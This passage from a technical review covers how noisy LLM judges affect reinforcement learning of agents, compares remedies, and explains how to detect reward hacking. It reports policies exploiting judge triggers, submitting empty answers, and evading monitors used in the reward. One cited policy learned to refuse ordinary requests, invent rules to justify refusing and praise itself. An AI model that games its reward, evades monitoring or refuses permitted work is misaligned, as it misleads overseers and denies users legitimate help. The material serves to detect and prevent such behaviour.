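The averages rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, and training took no longer. It isn't clear that resistance to outliers produced the gain. With the 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the average was 46.9% for GRPO alone, 47.8% with equal weights and 48.1% with median-based weights. So most of the gain didn't depend on the median-based weights that help in the worked example. Patel and colleagues offer another possible reason for the gain. They prove that GRPO's updates don't follow the gradient of any single objective when scores have more than two levels, and that splitting the scores into thresholds fixes this. However, their median-based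 weights and the rescaling they apply across each batch break the guarantee. The tests covered only single responses, not agent tasks.

### Correcting for known error rates

For a judge that only passes or fails an attempt, El Mansouri and colleagues use its error rates to adjust the reward. With $f_+$ as the judge's false-positive rate and $J$ as before, the corrected reward is:

$$\hat r = \frac{\text{score} - f_+}{J}$$

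For the earlier judge that passes 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, $J$ is 0.6, so the corrected reward is 1.17 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure. A correct attempt receives 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one receives 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. These averages are right, but any single reward can still be wrong.

The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes the shift by $f_+$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling by $J$. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division, as in Dr. GRPO, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without judge errors. They get the estimate by subtracting the variance that the errors add. The estimate can be badly wrong in a group of 8. If the judge in the example passes one attempt, the estimated variance is −0.33,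 and the method has to substitute a small positive constant.

With Dr. GRPO and the same pair of error rates for all tasks, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This has the same effect on the training objective as weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. The correction can restore the signal's strength relative to the penalty, but it can't identify wrong scores, and it also amplifies their noise.

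To estimate the rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500 in the case of school mathematics. They altered half of the correct answers to create wrong ones and checked which answers a trained reward model accepted. The percentages of mathematics problems solved were:

| Policy and reward model | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6 | 74.9 |
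| Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5 | 59.2 |

On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

A control suggests that the smaller gains are uncertain. It applied ordinary GRPO to the corrected reward, which should leave the advantages unchanged because GRPO divides by that reward's standard deviation. But with the first reward model, the control scored 72.8%, while uncorrected GRPO scored 76.5%. This 3.7-point difference between methods that should be equivalent is larger than the 2.7-point gain from the full correction.

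The method fails when $J$ is zero or negative and is very noisy when $J$ is close to zero. It also assumes that errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Error rates measured on artificially altered answers may not apply to a policy's own mistakes, and the rates can change as the policy learns.

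### A rubric for each kind of subgoal

In SCRIBE, Jiang and Ferraro try to stop the judge from switching standards by giving it a separate rubric for each kind of subgoal:

1. A language model divides sample attempts into subgoals and names the skill that each one needs.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar subgoals. Each group becomes a stored skill description with a scoring rubric and a list of common mistakes. Training began with 418 descriptions for mathematics and 472 for tool use.
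3. During training, a second model, the router, divides each new attempt into subgoals and finds the matching description for each.
4. The judge scores each subgoal from 0 to 3 using that description's rubric.

In a rubric for drawing conclusions from bounds, a subgoal gets a 2 if a whole number must be below 44.75 and the agent doesn't state that it is at most 44. In a rubric for tool use, a small formatting problem also gets a 2, misreading an important field gets a 1, and inventing a tool's output gets a 0. The agent that misread the price of a battery pack would therefore lose more points than if it had forgotten a bracket, provided the judge noticed the misreading.

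Jiang and Ferraro compared SCRIBE with the same judge scoring individual steps without these descriptions. The results, in percent, were:

| Policy and training | MATH500 | AIME25 | Tool use (BFCL-v4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 89.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, free scoring of steps | 92.3 | 51.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, SCRIBE | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 40.8 | 1.7 | 21.5 |
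| Llama-3.2-3B, free scoring of steps | 48.3 | 6.7 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SCRIBE | 63.4 | 15.8 | 30.8 |

SCRIBE won every comparison, but the rubrics may not account for the whole gain. SCRIBE also scores subgoals instead of steps and adjusts the scores according to how often each one preceded a correct final result.

SCRIBE's lead also depends on the weight given to the judge's score. These results use 0.3, the best weight in the ablation described earlier. At all other weights tested, SCRIBE did no better than free scoring on AIME25 and much worse on tool use. If Jiang and Ferraro tuned the weight for SCRIBE but not for free scoring, the comparison is biased in SCRIBE's favor.

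SCRIBE states that its rubrics significantly reduce the variance of the reward, but it doesn't measure this against the baseline judge. In a consistency check, SCRIBE's judge scored 20 fixed subgoals from mathematics and 20 from tool use five times each, at different points in training. Only two of the 40, both from tool use, received slightly different scores. This is good repeatability, though a four-level scale hides small changes, and scoring without rubrics might have been just as repeatable on the same subgoals. Having both judges repeatedly score the 40 subgoals and reworded versions of them would be an easy way to test the claim.

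SCRIBE requires the extra work of building the library, training a router with 4 billion weights, and running the router on every attempt. Jiang and Ferraro also regroup the subgoals every 1,000 training steps, so the standards can change as the policy changes.

### Separate estimates with fixed weights

Some judgments combine several decisions, such as how well a group travel plan suits each traveler and how much weight to give each traveler. Zheng and colleagues show that rewording a plan can change these weights. In one case with five travelers, the judge gave the two least satisfied people more weight than it usually did for reworded versions of the same plan. This change in weights alone lowered the score by 0.69 points on a 10-point scale.

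Their method, DECOMPR, estimates each traveler's satisfaction separately and combines the estimates with weights that it sets before seeing any plan. Travelers whose needs are harder to meet count for more:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(d_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(d_j/\tau)}$$

Here $d_i$ measures how demanding traveler $i$'s requirements are, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights can be. Suppose three travelers have difficulties of 5, 1 and 3, and a plan's satisfaction scores for them are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With $\tau = 2$, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the plan scores 0.55. Equal weights would give 0.72 and hide how badly the plan serves the first traveler.

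To measure consistency, the researchers had Gemini-3-Flash score rewritten versions of medium- and high-quality plans at temperature zero. Since this judge always repeated its score for identical text, all the variance came from the rewriting:

| Scoring method | Variance, 2 travelers | Variance, 8 travelers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Five quality criteria with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
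| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Separate satisfaction scores, judge sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Separate satisfaction scores, DECOMPR weights ($\tau = 5$) | 0.64 | 0.75 |

For eight travelers, separate scores reduced the variance from 1.57 to 0.96, and fixed weights reduced it to 0.75. For two travelers, one overall score was the most consistent. The checklist was the least consistent in both cases, so breaking a judgment into smaller questions doesn't always help. Changing an answer from yes to no moves the score much more than slightly changing a rating.

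Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with four of the rewards. On a 10-point measure of how well its plans served the group, the model scored 6.17 before this training. Afterward it scored 7.07 with DECOMPR, 6.50 with one overall score, 6.31 with the five criteria and 6.28 with the checklist. DECOMPR was also the only reward that improved fairness between travelers.

The five criteria gave more consistent scores than the single overall score for large groups but trained a slightly worse policy, so reducing variance isn't enough by itself. DECOMPR's advantage also comes partly from better evidence, because it checks facts and many constraints with tools and programs before asking the judge about softer preferences. Estimating each person's satisfaction separately takes more judge calls as the group grows.

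A similar problem arises if a step judge must combine relevance, correctness and progress into one number. SLATE avoids part of this problem by scoring the reasoning and the query separately and adding the scores. Using fixed weights for agent steps is a reasonable extension of the travel result, but that result does not establish that they work there.

### Scoring the same work again

Averaging repeated scores reduces noise only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each of $m$ scores has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $c$, the variance of the average is:

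$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (m-1)c}{m} = \sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

More scores shrink the second part but never the first.

Averaging repeated scores can make a step judge considerably more accurate if the errors are independent. In the earlier example, the differences between candidate next steps were so small that an advantage had the correct sign only 67% of the time. Averaging 4 scores per step would raise this to 81%, and averaging 16 to 96%. But for 8 attempts of 40 steps, 4 scores per step requires 1,280 judge calls per task, and 16 requires 5,120. Implicit step rewards, which need no judge for individual steps, may then be cheaper.

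Scoring the same text repeatedly can't remove error that comes from its wording. In the travel-plan test, averaging many scores of identical text would remove the variance of 0.42 from exact repeats but leave the 0.68 that rewriting added. If all of this variance is error, repeats share 62% of it, so the correlation $c$ is 0.62, and averaging even unlimited repeats reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.6 independent scores. Repeats also can't correct a judge's standards. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the average approaches the judge's typical weighting of the travelers, which may not be what the developer wants.

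During training, Patel and colleagues had their judge score each response up to 32 times and used the most common score. With MaxRL, the AlpacaEval result rose from 53.2% with one judge score per response to 54.6% with 16, then dipped at 32. ODRPO reached 57.2% with one score and 59.8% with 32. In this experiment, changing how the advantage was calculated helped more than adding 15 judge calls per response did, though the two could also work together.

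### Why a panel of judges adds so little

A panel of different judges might avoid the limits of repeating one judge, because different judges should make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

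The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would reduce the variance by as much as $m$ correlated ones is:

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

Nine judges therefore provide $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. The ceiling is $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, however many similar judges a developer adds:

| Judges | Effective votes | Error variance left |
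|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 46% |
| No limit | 2.6 | 39% |

Using three judges instead of one removes 41% of the variance, and going from five to nine removes another 5 percentage points. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. On two other sets, it did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Weighting the judges by estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

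A developer can get more from a panel by choosing judges whose errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured errors on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Leading proprietary models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. If the judges' errors were equally large, a panel with one of each would provide 1.9 effective votes, almost as many as the 2.1 from nine leading models. But the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test, so a simple average could still be worse than the best judge alone.

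These correlations come from comparing or classifying separate items. For GRPO, a developer should measure the correlation after subtracting each group's average. Gupta and Joshi found no experiments that used methods for combining judges in training.

### Majority or unanimous votes

For pass-or-fail rewards, a developer can also decide how many votes a success requires. *ZeroGUI* (2025) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, using a judge that examined all the screenshots from an attempt. The system asked the judge several times and rewarded the attempt if most of the answers, or all of them in a stricter version, indicated success. The researchers chose this approach because false positives did more harm than false negatives in their experiments.

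Unanimity reduces false positives but misses more successes. For the judge that passes 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, three independent votes would give:

| Rule | Incorrect attempts passed | Correct attempts missed | $J$ | Extra attempts, 1.5% success | Extra attempts, 75% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.60 | 40× | 2.8× |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.76 | 21× | 1.6× |
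| All three | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.70 | 5× | 2.7× |

The last two columns use the earlier formula for how many attempts a noisy judge requires compared with a perfect one. When successes are rare, unanimity is much better, even though it misses more than a quarter of them, because most attempts that a lenient judge passes are failures. When the agent succeeds 75% of the time, a majority vote is better. A developer could start with unanimity and switch to a majority vote as the agent improves. With five votes, unanimity would miss 41% of correct attempts.

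The calculation gives the best case for voting. If the judge accepts a misleading screenshot every time, all three votes will be wrong together.

### Which remedy for which noise

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies for reward errors against only one kind of error. The remedies for judge noise follow the same pattern:

| Kind of noise | Remedy | Where researchers tested it in training | Main gap in the evidence |
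|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 10 that vary between repeats | Thresholds (ODRPO) or repeated scores | Single responses to general instructions | A mistaken high score still dominates its group |
| Pass-or-fail errors with known rates | Noise-corrected GRPO | Mathematics and short programs | Small gains may be chance |
| Different standards for different steps | Rubrics for each skill (SCRIBE) | Mathematics and tool use | No comparison of variance with the baseline judge |
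| Changing weights between people | Separate estimates with fixed weights (DECOMPR) | Group travel planning | No test on steps of other agent tasks |
| False passes that vary between calls | Majority or unanimous votes | Agents using graphical interfaces | Votes can share the same error |
| Errors that differ between judges | A panel of dissimilar judges | None | Weaker judges can lower accuracy |

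## Detecting when the agent exploits the judge

Rubrics, voting and averaging can make a judge's scores more consistent, but even a perfectly consistent judge can ruin training, because the policy can learn to trigger any mistake the judge repeats.

Suppose a judge always gives a high score to any step where a coding agent ends with a confident claim of progress. Scoring the same step repeatedly shows no noise, but training with GRPO makes such claims more common whether or not the code improves.

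### Random errors and exploitable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and exploitable errors in a controlled experiment. Two models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, with rewards from a program that knew the right answers. The researchers then built errors into the program. In some runs it accepted wrong answers at random, and in others it accepted any answer with a particular feature. These are the percentages of new problems solved:

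| What the program accepted, besides correct answers | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 20% of wrong answers, at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 50% of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Answers containing a harmless word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Answers containing a word tied to a bad method | 0.6 | 2.0 |

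Rewarding half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Rewarding any answer that contained a particular irrelevant word left Qwen3-1.7B solving almost no problems. The model tended to use that word when it made up a result instead of calculating it, so rewarding the word also reinforced making up results. With a different, harmless word, the model mostly kept reasoning correctly, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled.

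To predict which words cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculate a feature's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain feature $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage answer $i$ would get from a perfect checker. A negative value means that answers with the feature are worse than average. The researchers trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

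| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase tied to bad answers caused a collapse, but a rarer one died out before the policy could exploit it. Phrases tied to good answers spread along with those answers, and then progress stalled. Neither the checker's initial error rate nor $J$, which predicts the effect of random errors, reveals these differences.

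The researchers also made the triggers less reliable. When the harmful word earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. A likely reason is that a policy relying on the trigger then averages a reward of 0.5 per answer, while one that solves 9 problems in 10 averages at least 0.9.

Making a judge more consistent can make it easier to exploit. If a trigger fools a judge in 80% of independent calls, it fools a majority of five votes 94% of the time. Voting does help against weak triggers, since one that works 30% of the time fools the majority only 16% of the time.

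### Which mistakes the policy finds first

Policies also find mistakes in the judge that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on the MATH problem set in which a judge passed or failed each answer. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the policy began submitting answers with no content, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 updates. If half of all runs collapse, three runs in a row will still look healthy one time in eight, so a single good run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

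A policy can't exploit a mistake that it never triggers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With $N$ responses per update, this gives the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,f$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per update, if a pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, its exposure is 3.1. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

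The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was this also the pattern the judge accepted most often. The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The judge's general accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3% was exploited in only one.

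The agent exploited the judge only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. Hard tasks are also the ones for which developers most want a judge.

The patterns were too rare in the original policy to cause trouble, so the researchers trained it to produce them before reinforcement learning. The results are therefore better evidence of which weakness a policy finds first than of how often exploitation occurs naturally. Scoring every step could increase the number of undeserved rewards. With 256 attempts of 40 steps each, a pattern that appears in 0.1% of steps and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn about 6 undeserved rewards per update. With 256 single responses and the same rates, it would earn about 0.15.

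### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this in March 2026 with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge:

1. The reference judge scored responses to varied instructions from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning.
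3. Each small judge supplied the rewards for training policies with 4 to 8 billion weights, for up to 1,200 updates.
4. The reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

The small judges agreed with the reference judge about equally well before policy training, but the policies trained on their scores turned out very differently. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure corrected for chance, multiplied by 100:

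| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement before training | Did the policy keep scoring well with the reference judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Yes |

With the judges that didn't reason, the training reward climbed toward the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the judges that had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, the reference scores kept rising, and rose much faster after 700 to 1,000 updates.

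Liu and colleagues then read the responses. One of the best-scoring policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that justified the refusal, and add text that praised it. They found this strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target it didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Reasoning had helped the policy find outputs that fooled stronger judges too, so a high score from a second judge doesn't rule out exploitation.

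### Why checks made before training go stale

Even a carefully tested judge can become less accurate as the policy changes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested verifiers on answers from 15 models and found that they rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17. If it had accepted 90% of correct answers throughout, its $J$ would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.07, leaving almost no signal. This comparison used different models, not one model in training, but an improving policy may cause the same problem.

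*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked the judge every 25 updates during training. It measured what share of the rubric criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

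A judge can also look more accurate than it is because the developer tuned its prompt on too few examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

### What to monitor during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score test answers every 20 updates. Both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. These opposite trends are better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap, because a fixed difference in strictness could produce a gap but couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

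A developer can watch for this with five checks:

1. **Keep a separate check out of the reward.** Every 20 to 25 updates, test the policy on tasks reserved for this purpose. Unit tests or another check of the real outcome are best. Otherwise, use a stronger judge from a different model family and, occasionally, human reviewers. The check must stay out of the reward because policies can learn to evade it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that this happened even with accurate monitors, and that simulated monitors with random errors worked at least as well as real ones of similar accuracy.
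2. **Plot the judge's reward against true success.** Use the same attempts for both curves. With 200 test tasks and a success rate of 25%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a small dip may be chance.
3. **Score a fixed set of old attempts again.** SCRIBE's repeated scoring of 40 fixed subgoals is one example. If the scores of these anchors change, the judge model, its prompt or its software may have changed. Stable anchors don't rule out exploitation, because they don't contain the policy's new behavior.
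4. **Track the spread of rewards within groups.** As well as warning of the echo trap, a narrowing spread can mean that every attempt now triggers the same error.
5. **Read samples from early and late in training.** Include the highest-scoring attempts, especially those that failed the separate check. If 10% of attempts exploit the judge, a random sample of 20 will miss them all about 12% of the time, while a sample of 50 will almost never do so.

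These checks, along with the earlier tests, help to separate four problems that can all look like "the agent isn't improving":

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| True success stays near zero, and most groups have identical outcome rewards | No signal | Measure success on each task over many attempts, then try easier tasks or starting points closer to the goal |
| Groups contain successes and failures, but training on outcomes alone is slow or erratic | Noisy credit | Use more attempts per update. If progress becomes steadier, try step-level credit |
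| The judge's ranking of the same attempts changes between scorings | Judge noise | Compare the variance of repeated scores with the differences between attempts, and train briefly without the judge |
| The judge's reward rises while true success stalls or falls | Exploitation | Remove the suspected feature from high-scoring attempts without changing the work, then score them again |
| The judge gives nearly every attempt a high score | Mastery or exploitation | Check true success on the same attempts |

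Researchers can test how much of the reward depends on a suspected feature by removing or rewording it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a policy trained on a process reward model, in which rephrasing the policy's responses eliminated 43% of the gain in reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely those responses are without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In four runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 updates of the reward's peak. The measure can't detect a flaw in the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with the stronger judge, models that judged without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

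Another language model can help to read the samples. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one known bias in each of eight settings. Policies exploited it in six, starting between updates 68 and 478. The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the gap between biased and unbiased rewards and the share of high-scoring responses using the shortcut had both passed set thresholds. An agent that compared early and late training logs detected all six cases, and its estimates of the start were off by an average of 20 updates. Monitors that examined responses in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

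### Retraining or changing the judge

A developer who finds a successful trigger can train the judge to reject it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false positives during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen on two sets of problems. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few runs with very many false positives probably accounted for much of the original average.

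Retraining didn't remove the underlying weakness. A new search found triggers that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment used only one combination of policy and judge. A developer should therefore repeat the search after each retraining, using responses from the current policy. If the policy has collapsed, the developer should return to an earlier saved version, since an accurate judge would reject every attempt and provide no training signal.

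Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to keep changing what the judge rewards. Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each update, keeping the same criteria for every attempt in a group so that the scores stay comparable. With the 8-billion-weight model, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on scientific ones. This slowed the exploitation but didn't end it. On the scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method.

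### Keeping part of the reward tied to a rule-based check

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that its world model learned to praise its own predictions and repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. In response, the researchers kept the program's checks in the reward, told the judge to require an exact match for content with only one correct version, and passed it only the final prediction, without the model's reasoning.

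Giving a rule-based reward a small weight alongside the judge may not remove the incentive to exploit the judge. Suppose an agent solves 25% of its tasks, and a trigger raises the judge's score by 0.4 but makes every attempt fail. If the judge has a weight of 0.9 and the rule-based reward 0.1, the agent gains 0.36 from the trigger and loses only 0.025. To remove the incentive, the rule-based reward's weight would have to exceed 62%, or 96% if the agent solved only 1.5% of its tasks. If the trigger doesn't reduce true success, no weight on the rule-based reward removes the incentive.

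Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one for some of the training updates. Where the flawed checker's errors had stalled learning, using the perfect checker for one update in 10 was enough to repair most of the damage. Where the errors had caused a collapse, the perfect checker was needed for every second update. The policy usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so it had little further effect and the perfect checker guided the learning.

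A developer can also limit when the judge influences training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which using a process reward model as the outcome reward cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.1% to 31.2%. Restricting the reward model to groups with no successful attempt avoided this exploitation. If any attempt succeeded, the rule-based check alone determined the ranking, so an attempt that fooled the reward model could never outrank a correct one.
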